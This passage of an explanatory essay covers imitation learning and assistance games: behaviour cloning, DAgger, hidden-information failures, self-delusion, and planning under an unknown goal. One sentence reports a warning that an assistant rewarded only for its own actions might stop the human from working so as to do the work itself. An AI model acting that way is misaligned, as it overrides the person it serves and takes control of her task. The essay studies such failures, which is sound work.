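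The distinction between mimeomorphic and polimorphic actions therefore shows that a learner cannot learn to help by copying examples from too few contexts, but not that a learner with many varied examples must fail. Collins drew a stronger conclusion in 2008. His example was the sentence "My spell-checker will correct weerd processor but won't correct world processor", where a human editor can see that both mistakes are deliberate. He thought that a machine could edit such passages reliably only if it took part in society as people do, and that no look-up table, however complex, would be enough. Language models now do this sort of editing routinely, and they learned much of it by predicting text that people had written. Collins also thought that no foreseeable machine could ride a bicycle in traffic as the local conventions require. Driverless taxis now carry passengers through city traffic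 in the United States and China, though their designers do not rely on copying alone.

These successes show that Collins and Kusch's line is a poor guide to what machines can do, though they do not prove that the machines understand society as its members do. Unlike a look-up table, which holds answers only for the cases somebody entered, a trained policy also answers new cases, and in editing, at least, a great many of those answers are good.

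One of Collins's arguments has held up better. He says in a footnote that even an ingenious table will fail in a changing world unless people keep updating it. A policy trained on office life in 2019 would have learned to offer visitors a handshake. By the spring of 2020 many visitors would have found this alarming, and more records from 2019 would not have corrected the mistake. A policy might still adapt if it had learned from people who lowered their hands when they saw a visitor step back. Ryle's marksman similarly checks where his last shot landed before he aims the next. To copy this, a policy needs observations that include the results of its earlier attempts and demonstrations that include people correcting themselves.

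The learner must also be able to observe what the expert was responding to, and machines that copy experts often cannot.

### Different routes to the same performance

The philosopher Stephen Turner thinks that, even among people, a successful apprentice does not end up with the same mapping in her head as the expert. Turner (1994) argued that there is no plausible mechanism by which a shared practice could pass from one person to another, and *Tacitness in Practice Theory* (Turner, 2013) restates the argument. To share a complicated set of tacit assumptions, two people would each have to acquire an exact copy. People often misunderstand one another even when they speak plainly, so the copying would need a far more reliable channel, and nobody has found one. At its most successful, training gives people similar outward performances, which doesn't show that they have the same thing in their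 heads. In *An Interview with Stephen Turner* (Shove, Baeriswyl and Turner), he says that people do not have "cookie cutter brains" that have all downloaded the same program.

Turner attributes the similarity to the feedback each person receives and to the public things people deal with, including objects. He suggests that Native Americans became skilled riders while perhaps taking little or nothing from European traditions of horsemanship. They would have learned a good deal from the horse itself. Scrub nurses in different hospitals likewise handle similar instruments, and they may develop similar habits without a common teacher.

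If Turner is right, we can't single out a machine for criticism because it has acquired only the outward performance, since a human apprentice does not receive a copy of her teacher's knowledge either. Collins agrees with part of this. According to Turner's *Introduction*, Collins holds that when a machine can replace a person, we can't infer from this whether the two work in the same way.

People or machines that work differently may agree in familiar situations and then diverge in new ones. Wittgenstein's pupil and his teacher agree for the first 500 numbers. Collins describes experiments in which judges could not tell colour-blind people from people with normal colour vision by questioning them. The colour-blind participants had spent their lives among people who talk about colour and had learned to talk about it the same way. Other researchers have disputed what the experiments mean,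 but the test was clearly limited because it used only conversation. The judges might have detected red-green colour blindness at once by handing a participant two unlabelled wires and asking for the red one.

Turner can accept all this, and one of his own stories illustrates it. He once had a Chinese head of department who often fell silent during their conversations. Turner assumed he had not been clear enough, so he repeated his point more forcefully, and the man grew quieter. Turner eventually learned from a travel guide that the silence meant disagreement. In the interview with Shove and colleagues, he says that people do not realise someone is following a different practice until something goes wrong or somebody explains it.

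This supports his view that people who get on well together may have learned quite different things. The difference matters to anyone who depends on a helper. An assistant who took silence for confusion could work for this man for months without trouble as long as he agreed with her suggestions, but she would press him harder the first time he silently disagreed.

The assistant would not need to become like her employer to avoid this. The philosopher Theodore Schatzki, whose reply Turner discusses, holds that people can take part in a practice together without sharing everything, because their actions can be coordinated in other ways. A surgeon and a scrub nurse have different skills, and the operation goes well if their actions fit together. The assistant could likewise reach decisions in her own way, but her employer could not judge how she reached them from a record of the months in which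 he agreed with everything she proposed.

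## When does a machine that copies an expert go wrong?

Engineers who train a machine to copy an expert, like the employer who had agreed with everything his assistant proposed, know little about how the copy will behave in new situations. The training score measures how well the machine predicts what the expert did in situations the expert got into. In use, the machine has to act in situations its own actions have led to, often without information the expert had.

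### Learning by prediction

Behaviour cloning trains a policy to predict the expert's next action. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, write this aim as a loss, a quantity that training tries to make small:

$$L(\pi)=\sum_{i=1}^{n}\sum_{h=1}^{H}\log\frac{1}{\pi(a_h^i\mid x_h^i)}$$

Each of the $n$ recordings has $H$ steps, and each step pairs what the learner could observe, $x$, with the action the expert took, $a$. If the policy gave the nurse's actual action a probability of 90 per cent, that step adds 0.11 to the loss. At 50 per cent it adds 0.69, and at 1 per cent it adds 4.6, so confident mistakes add the most. Language models use the same loss to learn to predict text.

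Every $x$ in the formula comes from the expert's own recordings, so the loss doesn't depend on what would happen after the policy made a mistake. It also doesn't depend on how much harm the mistake would do. A policy that offers the wrong scissors gets the same loss as one that offers an unsterile pair, if both gave the right action the same probability.

### Small mistakes that grow

Someone who watches only perfect laps of a race track never sees how to steer back from the edge. *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* (Ross, Gordon and Bagnell, 2010) demonstrated this problem with a racing game, Super Tux Kart. A human steered a kart round a track that floats in space, so the kart could fall off at any point. A simple policy then learned from these laps to steer using a small image of the screen. Training it on more laps did not reduce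 its falls, because the laps were nearly all alike and contained few recoveries.

A theorem that Ross and Bagnell had proved earlier limits how bad this can get. Suppose that on the expert's own path the clone departs from his choice with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step, that the task lasts $T$ steps, and that no step can cost more than 1. If $J$ is the expected total cost, then

$$J(\text{clone})\le J(\text{expert})+T^2\varepsilon$$

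One $T$ comes from the number of chances to make a first mistake, and the other from the number of steps that mistake can spoil. With $\varepsilon = 0.001$ and $T = 100$, the chance of a mistake somewhere in the task is at most 10 per cent and the damage is at most 100, so the bound is 10. If the first mistake ruined every step from then on, the expected damage would be about 4.9, because a first mistake comes on average about halfway through. The bound is therefore about twice the expected damage in that case, and it quadruples when the task is twice as long.

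If the learner practises and the expert tells it what he would have done in the situations it reaches, the extra loss is at most $uT\varepsilon$, where $u$ is the most that one wrong action can add if the expert takes over straight afterwards. If he can recover at once, as when a surgeon hands back the wrong scissors, $u$ is about 1 and the bound falls from 10 to 0.1. If he can't recover at all, as when a nurse has thrown away a tissue sample, $u$ can be as large as $T$ and the bound goes back up to 10.

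The hundredfold difference also slightly overstates the benefit of correction, because $\varepsilon$ in the second bound is the error rate on the learner's own path, where it is harder to be right 999 times in 1,000.

Ross and colleagues named their method for collecting these corrections DAgger, short for Dataset Aggregation. It has four steps:

1. Record the expert doing the task, and train a first policy to imitate him.
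2. Let the policy do the task, and keep the situations it gets into.
3. Ask the expert what he would have done in each of those situations.
4. Add his answers to all the earlier data, train a new policy on the whole collection, and return to step 2.

In the early rounds, the engineers may let the expert choose some of the actions, because a poor first policy would otherwise fill the data with situations that a better one never reaches. At the end, they keep the policy that does best in a separate test.

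In the racing game, each round added one lap, and after 15 rounds the kart never fell off. Ross and colleagues also tried Super Mario Bros., where the expert was a planning program that could see the game's internal state. It always jumped over obstacles from a distance. The clone sometimes got stuck right against one, because no demonstration began from that position. With DAgger, the policy got stuck in early rounds, the expert supplied the right buttons to press, and later policies got free. Their best average distance was about 3,000 units on stages roughly 4,250 units long.

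DAgger helped much less in a third test, which involved reading handwritten words letter by letter. Accuracy rose only from 83.6 to 85.5 per cent, probably because a wrong letter changed little of the policy's next input.

DAgger resembles apprenticeship. The Glasgow physicists tried measuring sapphire themselves while Checkhov watched and corrected them, so they learned about mistakes he would never have made alone. But the expert in DAgger often has to name the right action for a machine he is not controlling. According to *Policy-Calibrated DAgger* (2026), constant switching between the policy's actions and the expert's makes a robot oscillate, which makes it hard for experts to give useful corrections. In a variant called HG-DAgger, the expert watches, takes over when the situation becomes unsafe, and hands back control once it is safe. Senior surgeons supervise in much the same way.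 Beane's robotic surgery trainees show the risk, which is that a trainee whose supervisor takes over early gets little practice.

### A smaller gap than it seemed

Foster and colleagues showed that cloning with the logarithmic loss can do much better than the $T^2$ bound suggests. For years that bound had seemed a good reason to prefer DAgger to cloning.

The old argument starts from the error rate per step, but the same rate can come from very different distributions of errors. With recordings of 100 steps each, an error rate of 0.001 could mean that the clone makes a single mistake in one recording in ten. If each mistake ruined its whole task, an average of 0.1 × 100 = 10 steps per task would be ruined. The same rate could also mean that the clone is wrong at every step of one recording in a thousand and makes no mistakes in the rest, in which case the average is only 0.001 × 100 = 0.1.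 Foster and colleagues therefore counted the tasks in which the clone departs from the expert at least once. The two follow the same path until the first departure, so this count is the same whichever of them is in control.

For an expert who always does the same thing in the same situation, they proved that with probability at least $1-\delta$

$$V(\text{expert})-V(\text{clone})\le\frac{8R\,\log(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

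Here $V$ is the expected total reward, $R$ is the most reward one task can yield, $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies the learner chooses from, and $n$ is again the number of recordings. With a million candidate policies, 10,000 recordings and $\delta = 0.05$, the clone loses at most 1.4 per cent of $R$. The formula does not include the number of steps, but if every step earns its own reward, $R$ grows with the length of the task, so the loss grows in proportion to $T$ instead of $T^2$.

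The result assumes that the expert's policy is one of the candidates. The improvement also depends on using the same parameters at every step, as language models do. Foster and colleagues proved that, under these assumptions, no interactive method can do better in general. In their experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, longer tasks did not widen the gap between clone and expert once they had put rewards on a common scale, which agreed with the theory. Experts who vary their choices at random can be harder to copy, but interaction does not remove that difficulty in general.

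All this is reassuring about machines that choose from a list, such as one of instruments or words, but less so about machines that have to move an arm. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (2025) proves that a clone's error can grow exponentially with the number of steps, even in systems that look harmless. If an arm's deviation grew by 5 per cent at each step, it would be more than 130 times as large after 100 steps. Plain cloning avoids this if the expert's data are varied enough to include positions slightly off the ideal path. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) adds a second remedy, in which the robot commits to several actions at a time.

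A robotic scrub nurse may therefore learn which instrument to pass from fairly ordinary recordings, but it needs deliberately less tidy demonstrations to learn how to pass it.

### What the expert knew

If the right action depends on hidden information, which the demonstrator used but the learner cannot observe, no number of recordings will make up for it. *Bridging the Imitation Gap by Adaptive Insubordination* (Weihs, Jain and colleagues, 2020) gives an example called Poisoned Doors.

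There are $N$ doors. Door 1 has a combination lock, and entering the right code gives a reward of 1, while a wrong code gives nothing. The other doors are unlocked. One of them, chosen at random each time, gives a reward of 2, and each of the rest gives a reward of $-2$. The expert knows which door has the reward of 2 and opens it every time. The learner sees the same doors but does not know which one that is.

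In the recordings, the expert opens each of the $N-1$ unlocked doors equally often. A perfectly trained clone therefore picks one of them at random. It finds the good door with probability $1/(N-1)$ and a bad one otherwise, so its expected return is

$$\frac{1}{N-1}\times 2+\frac{N-2}{N-1}\times(-2)=-\frac{2(N-3)}{N-1}$$

With 11 doors, one of the ten unlocked doors is good, and the expected return is 0.2 − 1.8 = −1.6. The code for door 1 never changes, so a learner could find it by trial and error and then earn 1 every time. But the expert never opens door 1, so his recordings don't contain the code.

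The clone picks each door with a probability of 10 per cent, which exactly matches how often the expert picks it. Weihs and colleagues proved that, in general, the clone's policy is the average of what the expert would do in all the real situations that look the same to the learner. Here, it averages ten decisions that are each right for their own case, and the result is a reckless gamble. More recordings would only bring each probability closer to 10 per cent. DAgger would not help either, because the expert would keep naming the good door, and his answers would look random to the learner.

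Developers often clone an expert first and then improve the clone with reinforcement learning. In this case starting from a clone is a handicap, because the clone has to unlearn its habit of opening the free doors and then find the code by chance. If the code has six digits, a random guess has a one-in-a-million chance of being right.

In their second example, an agent stands in the middle of a corridor with a goal at one end. The expert can see the goal and walks to it, but the clone can see only one step ahead. The expert goes left in half the recordings and right in the other half, so the clone moves left or right at random at each step until it can see one of the ends. If the goal is ten steps away, the clone needs 91 steps on average to reach it. A sensible agent with the same limited view would need only 19 on average, because it would pick one direction and turn round only if the goal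 was not at that end.

The expert in these examples never has to look for anything, so the clone gets no demonstrations of looking. Similarly, a nurse who knows what the surgeon wants has no reason to ask, so her records will contain few questions for a learner without her knowledge to copy. An assistant that plans can at least work out whether a question is worth the delay.

Weihs and colleagues' remedy is to imitate selectively. Their system, ADVISOR, trains a second policy to predict the expert from the learner's observations. The learner imitates the expert where this policy succeeds and relies on reward where it fails. Across 13 tasks, this worked better than imitation alone, reward alone, or the two in sequence. But somebody has to supply the reward, because recordings of an expert, such as a good nurse, do not include one.

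### A test for whether imitation is possible

A learner can copy an expert well without knowing everything the expert knew. In *Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim (2022) worked out how much of that knowledge the learner can lack, using diagrams with an arrow from each cause to its effect.

In their main example, a drone films a highway driver from above. The video shows the speeds and positions of the cars but not the tail light of the car in front. In the diagram, arrows run from the positions and the tail light to the driver's acceleration, and from all three to the outcome, which is how well the driving goes.

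To apply the test, we erase the arrows that leave the expert's action, then look for a set of things the learner can observe that, once known, leave no connection between the action and the outcome. This means that once we know those things, knowing the expert's choice must not help us predict the outcome, apart from the effect of the choice itself. If such a set exists, the learner can match the expert's results by copying how his choices depend on it. If none exists, the diagram alone cannot guarantee that any policy will match his results.

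The highway example fails the test. With the outgoing arrow erased, the acceleration and the outcome are still connected through a common cause, the tail light, which the drone did not film. In a simplified version where every quantity is either 0 or 1, the driver does the right thing every time, but a clone that copies his choices from the video does it half the time. If the tail light affected the driver's choice but not what counts as good driving, the connection would disappear and cloning would work.

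Kumor, Zhang and Bareinboim (2022), in *Sequential Causal Imitation Learning with Unobserved Confounders*, give a more hopeful example. A learner with cameras but no microphone imitates a human driver who reacts to car horns. If the cameras show the cars in front, behind and to the side, they show everything that makes the other drivers honk, so the learner can imitate the human perfectly. Without the side cameras, it is right only half the time. The learner does not need the expert's senses if it can get the relevant information another way. The paper also extends the test to tasks with several decisions, and finds that a later decision can sometimes make up for an earlier one that the learner had no way to get right.

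Both tests are hard to apply in practice because whoever draws the diagram has to know what the expert responds to. The retired surgical teams did not mention anticipating one another's needs until they saw themselves doing it on video, so an engineer who interviewed a scrub nurse might easily leave out the most important arrow. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim also show that imitation is sometimes possible even when a diagram fails the test, depending on the particular numbers in the records.

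### Mistaking a guess for knowledge

Hidden information causes further trouble when the learner acts more than once. A sequence model, such as a language model, predicts the next item in a series from everything before it. When it acts, its own earlier actions become part of the series. Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in *Shaking the foundations*, found that this can lead to what they call self-delusion, and explained it using an example with two boxes.

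One box contains a prize and the other a frog. An expert who has been told where the prize is always opens the right box. A model that learns from records of this expert finds that he opens each box half the time and that a prize always follows. While it is only predicting the expert, this is correct. If he opens box 1, the prize must be there:

$$P(\text{prize in 1}\mid\text{opens 1})=\frac{1\times\frac12}{1\times\frac12+0\times\frac12}=1$$

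Now the model has to choose for itself, and it picks box 1 at random. It predicts a prize with certainty, because in the records a prize followed every time. But whoever made the recorded choices knew where the prize was. Since the model picked at random, the probability of a prize is still one half.

The repair is to treat the model's own action as an intervention, which in causal theory means a change made from outside that carries no news about its usual causes. A random choice picks box 1 with probability one half wherever the prize is, so the calculation becomes

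$$P(\text{prize in 1}\mid do(\text{open 1}))=\frac{\frac12\times\frac12}{\frac12\times\frac12+\frac12\times\frac12}=\frac12$$

The model may still learn from what it finds in the box. As Ortega and colleagues put it, "one cannot learn from one's own actions, but only from their effects".

A robotic scrub nurse could make the same mistake with scissors. In its training records, nurses who passed dissecting scissors had usually seen that the surgeon was about to cut tissue. If the robot passes them as a guess, it may then infer from its own action that the surgeon wants to cut tissue, and prepare the next instrument for that. A chatbot can likewise build on a fact it has made up.

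The learner can keep making the mistake even after clear evidence against it. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* (Swamy, Choudhury and colleagues, 2022) studies a task with five levers, one of which is correct throughout. The expert knows which one but occasionally pulls the wrong one. The learner does not know, but after each pull it gets feedback on whether the lever was correct, and this feedback is sometimes false.

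Suppose the expert pulls the wrong lever 1 per cent of the time and the signal is false 20 per cent of the time. The learner pulls lever 1 at random, and the signal is "wrong". A learner that treats its own pull as an intervention gives lever 1 about a 6 per cent probability of being correct. A learner that treats the pull as the expert's gives it 96 per cent, because a false signal is more likely than an expert's mistake. This second learner pulls lever 1 again, gets another "wrong", and becomes more confident. In Swamy and colleagues' simulations, such learners could still be pulling their first lever after 2,000 steps. They were right one time in five, no better than chance. Small changes in the two error rates determined whether this happened.

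Swamy and colleagues call this behaviour latching. Developers of self-driving cars had already seen it in clones that simply repeated their last steering or braking action.

Learning from its own attempts can stop a learner from latching. In DAgger, the expert corrects a history that the learner produced, so the training data contain bad guesses followed by good corrections. Swamy and colleagues proved that such a learner can match the expert's average performance in the long run on two main conditions: its observations must eventually reveal what the expert knew, and early mistakes must be recoverable. The learner also needs a policy that can use its history. The same result holds for some methods that don't consult the expert again but let the learner practise and compare its overall behaviour with the expert's.

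One experiment tested this with a simulated running animal that had to keep to a target speed. The expert knew the speed, but the learner could tell only whether it was going too fast or too slowly. The clone ran worse when it could also see its last five steps, which should have helped it work out the target. The extra history did not harm DAgger, and with enough training it made DAgger better at predicting the expert's actions.

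The qualification "in the long run" matters because it allows any number of early mistakes. But Poisoned Doors ends after one door, and a surgeon cannot wait 2,000 steps for the right instrument.

### When cloning succeeds

Cloning works when the learner observes everything the expert's decision depended on. Zhang, Kumor and Bareinboim proved that copying the expert's choice probabilities then produces the same results. Cloning often also works when the learner can infer the missing facts from recent observations. In *To Distill or Decide?*, Song, Rohatgi and colleagues (2025) trained experts that knew the exact state of a simulated walking body, then trained learners to copy them from a few recent observations. The learners were competitive with reinforcement learning when the body moved predictably, but fell behind as the researchers added random noise to its movements, which made its exact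 state harder to infer.

The expert that performed best was not always the best one to copy. Song and colleagues got better copies from experts trained with extra noise, probably because such experts rely less on fine details that the learner cannot see.

The learner must also be able to represent the expert's policy. Zhang, Gai and colleagues (2026) tested this with language models in *When Does Online Imitation Learning Help in LLM Post-Training?* They improved a model by reinforcement learning, treated the result as the expert, and trained the original model on the expert's answers, a method called supervised fine-tuning. The two models had the same architecture, so the learner could represent the expert's policy. It matched the expert on number puzzles and mathematics problems, and an interactive method, in which the expert scored the learner's own answers, did not improve the result.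 When a model with 3 billion parameters learned instead from DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp, which solves more than 95 per cent of the school problems in the test, it fell well short of that expert.

A learner with a small network may still do well if it does not have to copy everything the expert does. A nurse might lay out her instruments in any of several equally good orders, and the learner could use up much of its capacity on reproducing her particular one. In *When Does On-Policy Interaction Help?*, Viano, Moulin and colleagues (2026) designed a method that needs to represent only how good each action would turn out to be. In small simulated control tasks, it beat both cloning and DAgger, with the largest gains when the learner's network was much smaller than the expert's. They also proved that recordings alone are not enough to learn this way, and that the learner has to be able to question the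 expert about its own attempts.

Correction also helps language models with long tasks. Li, Qiang and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents*, trained two small models to fix real software bugs by copying a larger coding model. Here are the shares of bugs fixed on SWE-bench Verified, a standard set of such tasks:

| Training | Student with 4 billion parameters | Student with 8 billion parameters |
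|---|---|---|
| None on this task | 11.2% | 7.7% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 22.9% | 23.4% |
| DAgger | 27.3% | 29.8% |

The smaller student learned to submit solutions as its teacher did much more thoroughly than it learned to get them right. Before fine-tuning, it submitted a solution for 52 per cent of the tasks. Afterwards, it submitted one for 98 per cent but fixed fewer than a quarter of the bugs.

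Li and colleagues also measured how much the smaller student differed from the teacher in situations the student had reached by itself. Under fine-tuning the difference shrank and then grew, while under DAgger it stayed low. Compounding errors would produce this pattern, but the student may also have been too small to represent its teacher's policy, and the experiment does not separate the two explanations.

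Even when all these conditions hold, Foster and colleagues' bound only compares the clone's average performance with the expert's over the mix of tasks in the recordings. In the example with 10,000 recordings, the clone could lose up to 1.4 per cent of the reward. If one operation in a hundred has an unusual goal, a clone could fail at it every time and still be within the bound.

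## How does an assistant plan for a goal it has not been told?

An assistant that plans can help with a goal that appears in no recording, as long as it treats the goal as something to find out. Researchers describe this situation mathematically as an assistance game.

### The rules of the game

*AssistanceZero* (Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues, 2025) defines the game as follows. The world has a state, $s$, for example the position of everything in an operating theatre. The human and the assistant each have their own set of possible actions, as a surgeon can cut and a nurse can fetch. At every step the human takes an action $a^H$ and the assistant takes an action $a^R$, and the world moves to a new state with probabilities that depend on the old state and both actions. Both players then receive the same reward, $R(s, a^H, a^R; \theta)$. Here $\theta$ is the human's goal, which determines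 how much each result is worth. The human knows $\theta$, but the assistant starts with only a probability for each possible value.

If the human follows policy $\pi_H$ and the assistant follows $\pi_R$, their joint expected return over $T$ steps is

$$J(\pi_H,\pi_R)=\mathbb{E}\left[r_1+\gamma r_2+\gamma^2 r_3+\dots+\gamma^{T-1}r_T\right]$$

Here $r_1$ is the shared reward at the first step, $r_2$ the reward at the second, and so on. The number $\gamma$, between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. The average covers all the goals the human might have, weighted by their probabilities, so an assistant that is useless for a likely goal scores badly.

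It matters that the two players share the reward. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding an assistant only for its own actions, but warned that this could be dangerous because the assistant might stop the human from working to do the work itself.

Two groups of researchers developed the model. *A Decision-Theoretic Model of Assistance* (Fern, Natarajan and colleagues, 2014; earlier version 2007) describes a person with a hidden goal, such as a dish to cook or a computer folder to find, and an assistant that sees everything except the goal. It treats the person as part of the assistant's surroundings, with habits that need not be sensible. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) makes the person a second player, who can choose her actions partly to inform the assistant.

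Hadfield-Menell and colleagues were trying to improve on inverse reinforcement learning, which works out what a person wants from what she does. A robot using this method could watch someone in the morning and learn that she wants coffee. But if the robot adopted her goal as its own, it would try to get coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot instead earns its reward when the person gets her coffee.

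Two players who each reason about the other are hard to analyse. The problem becomes simpler if the human's policy is fixed, meaning that the probability of each action she might take depends only on the state and her goal. The assistant can then treat her actions as chance events with known probabilities for each goal. Only the assistant still has decisions to make, and the goal is the only thing it cannot see. This makes the problem a partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), a result that Laidlaw and colleagues credit to Shah and colleagues (2020). The assistant does not have to remember the full history, because its current probabilities for the goals already include all the information the history provides about them.

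### Asking or guessing

A small example shows how planning differs from copying. The principal wants A with probability 0.6 and B with probability 0.4. The reward is 1 for the right help and −1 for the wrong help. The assistant can also ask which she wants, and she will answer truthfully. Asking lowers the reward by 0.2.

If the assistant guesses A, its expected reward is 0.6 − 0.4 = 0.2. If it asks first, it always gives the right help, and its reward is 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. A planner compares the two rewards and chooses to ask.

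A clone trained on records of a helper who already knew the goal in each case never asks, because that helper never asked. The helper chose A in 60 per cent of the records, so the clone chooses A 60 per cent of the time, regardless of what the principal wants. It is right with probability 0.6 × 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.4 = 0.52, so its average reward is 0.52 − 0.48 = 0.04. If engineers made it always take its most probable action, its average reward would rise to 0.2, but it still would not ask.

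An assistant trained to imitate a helper who did not know the goal, and asked about it, learns to ask and then act on the answer. It earns 0.8, the same as the planner. Imitation works here because the helper knew no more about the goal than the assistant does.

The planner and this second clone differ once conditions change. Asking is better whenever $1 - c > 0.2$, where $c$ is the cost of the question, so it is worth asking at any cost below 0.8. If $p$ is the probability of the likelier goal, the general rule is to ask when

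$$c < 2(1-p)$$

At $p = 0.95$ the limit falls to 0.1, so a question with a penalty of 0.2 is no longer worthwhile. Now suppose $p = 0.6$ and a surgeon is trying to stop a bleed, so the penalty for asking might be 1.2. A planner that knew this would guess and score 0.2 on average. The clone would ask and score $-0.2$, unless its records included helpers who kept quiet at such moments and it could observe what made those moments different.

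### Watching before asking

Often the assistant can learn the goal without a question, because people act differently when they want different things. Bayes' rule tells it how far to change its mind. After the principal takes action $a$ in state $s$, the probability of each goal becomes

$$P(\theta\mid a)=\frac{P(\theta)\,\pi_H(a\mid s,\theta)}{\sum_{\theta'}P(\theta')\,\pi_H(a\mid s,\theta')}$$

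The term $\pi_H(a \mid s, \theta)$ comes from the human model, which predicts what the principal will do, given a goal.

Let A be dissecting scissors and B stitch scissors, with the same probabilities as before. The surgeon has said "Scissors please", and the nurse's human model says that surgeons who want stitch scissors reach for the loose end of the thread 90 per cent of the time, while those who want dissecting scissors do so 20 per cent of the time. If he reaches for the thread, the probability of stitch scissors rises from 40 per cent to

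$$\frac{0.4\times0.9}{0.4\times0.9+0.6\times0.2}=0.75$$

At 75 per cent, a guess would earn 0.5, so the nurse should still ask and earn 0.8. If he does not reach for it, the probability that he wants dissecting scissors rises to 92 per cent, and passing them without a question earns about 0.85. A nurse who watches his hand first and asks only if she still needs to can expect to earn 0.824. That is 0.024 more than she would earn by asking immediately, so she should wait as long as the delay reduces her reward by less than that. Fern and colleagues include "do nothing" among the assistant's actions for this reason. They point out that a person's first few actions often reveal her goal even if the assistant does nothing.

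Some work is useful whichever goal the principal has. A nurse who does not know which scissors the surgeon wants can wipe the blood off both pairs, and if she does this while she watches, she loses no time by waiting. In the building game that Laidlaw and colleagues designed, digging the foundation of a house requires very little knowledge of what the house will look like, while adding the final decorations requires a lot. An assistant that plans would therefore tend to start with the foundation and leave the decorations until it has seen more.

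The assistant can apply the same rule to a correction. An assistant has drafted 20 letters and is 90 per cent sure that its employer likes them formal. She changes "Dear Dr Patel" to "Dear Anil" in the first. If people who like formal letters make such a change 2 per cent of the time, and people who like informal ones 60 per cent of the time, the probability that she likes informal letters rises from 10 to 77 per cent. An assistant that treated the change as evidence about her goal, rather than as an order about one letter, would revise the other 19 or ask whether it should.

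Waiting, asking, doing generally useful work and learning from corrections all follow from the joint return, so the designer does not have to reward any of them separately. We would also expect them of responsive help, because each makes the assistant's later actions depend on what the principal wants.

### When several goals fit

The employer may like informal letters, or she may be an old friend of Dr Patel's. Her correction fits both explanations, but they imply different changes to the other 19 letters.

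This problem is general. Ng and Russell (2000), in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that many reward functions can make the same observed behaviour optimal. In the extreme case, any behaviour is optimal for a person who does not care what happens, so no behaviour can rule out indifference. Seeing someone in more varied situations can help, just as a letter to a stranger would help to settle what the employer likes. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, showed that sufficiently different environments can resolve the ambiguity for a class of problems in which people choose partly at random.

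That remedy requires us to know how well people pursue their goals. An employer who does her expenses at midnight before the deadline may like working under pressure, or she may wish she had started a week earlier. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, proved that we cannot work out from behaviour alone both what a person wants and how they pursue it. A person who always picks the best way to get something acts just like a person who wants the opposite and always picks the worst way to get it. We cannot tell which of them we are watching by observing more environments or by preferring the simpler explanation. They conclude that we need assumptions about what people want that do not come from observation. A nurse relies on such an assumption when she takes for granted that the surgeon is trying to help the patient.

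An assistant does not always need to identify the goal. If every plausible goal calls for the same instrument, it can pass that instrument without knowing which goal is correct. The ambiguity does harm only when the goals call for different help, which is also when asking a question is most useful.

The principal can also make her goal easier to infer. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give an example in which a human makes two items, any mix of paperclips and staples, and then a robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose the human values a paperclip at 0.49 and a staple at 0.51. On her own she would make two staples, worth 1.02. But a robot that had considered every preference equally likely would conclude that she prefers staples, probably by a wide margin, and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each instead, she gives up 0.02, but the robot infers that she values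 them equally and makes 50 of each, worth 50. So the best way to do a task isn't always the best way to show what one wants, and the human needs no separate reward for teaching because she benefits from what the robot then makes.

### A robot that cannot be corrected

Teaching works only if the assistant recognizes it as teaching. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (Lazarski and Fernández Fisac, 2026) describes a human and a robot who have stacked two blocks and each have one left to place. The human may want a wide shape, which needs both remaining blocks at the side, or a tall one, which needs one at the side and one on top.

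Say that the robot starts out 80 per cent sure of the tall shape, but the human wants the wide one and places her block at the side. The robot assumes that she acts as she would if she were alone. Someone who wanted the wide shape would certainly start at the side, and someone who wanted the tall one would do so half the time, because the order makes no difference to her. The probability of the wide shape is therefore

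$$\frac{0.2\times1}{0.2\times1+0.8\times0.5}=\frac13$$

The robot applies Bayes' rule correctly but puts its block on top and completes the wrong shape. The human could not have corrected it in time, because placing her own block on top would also have ruled out the wide shape.

Lazarski and Fernández Fisac have the robot expect her to choose her action with its reaction in mind. If she wanted the tall shape, she could show this by placing her block on top, without giving anything up. So if she places it at the side, the robot can infer that she wants the wide shape, whatever it believed beforehand. They proved that one round of this reasoning gives the best possible result when every goal has its own signal and the person gives up nothing by signalling.

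But a person who wants the tall shape may place her first block at the side without thinking about signals. The first robot builds the wrong shape only when she wants the wide one, which is 20 per cent of the time. The second robot is never wrong with a person who signals. With a person who does not, it is wrong whenever she wants the tall shape and happens to start at the side, which is 0.8 × 0.5 = 40 per cent of the time. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac reply to this kind of criticism that their robot at least responds more to what the human does, which gives her more control over the result. That is an advantage for someone who works with the robot every day and can learn its conventions, but a stranger may be better off with the first robot.

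### Planning is expensive

To plan, the assistant must consider what the principal might do next, how it might respond, and what each action would reveal about every possible goal. Fern and colleagues proved that finding the best policy is PSPACE-complete, even if every action has a predictable result. Roughly, this means the problem is as hard as any that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory.

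Helpers can often do well with much less calculation. Fern and colleagues studied tasks in which the assistant makes an offer before each of the person's actions, such as opening a door or suggesting a folder. A simple rule is to make the offer that suits the largest share of the goals still possible, weighted by their probabilities. Every time the person turns an offer down, at least half of the remaining probability disappears. They proved that the expected number of rejected offers is at most the entropy of the goals,

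$$-\sum_\theta P(\theta)\log_2 P(\theta)$$

which measures how uncertain the assistant is at the start. With 1,000 equally likely folders this is about 10, so the assistant makes no more than about ten wrong suggestions on average, however long the task. In their experiments, looking further ahead improved the results by a small margin and took much more computing.

The proof assumes that the person accepts every offer that suits her and that a wrong offer does no harm. Suggesting the wrong folder does almost no harm, because she can ignore it. The rule would be a bad guide for a nurse deciding whether to throw away a tissue sample, because an assistant has to think ahead when it cannot undo its mistakes.

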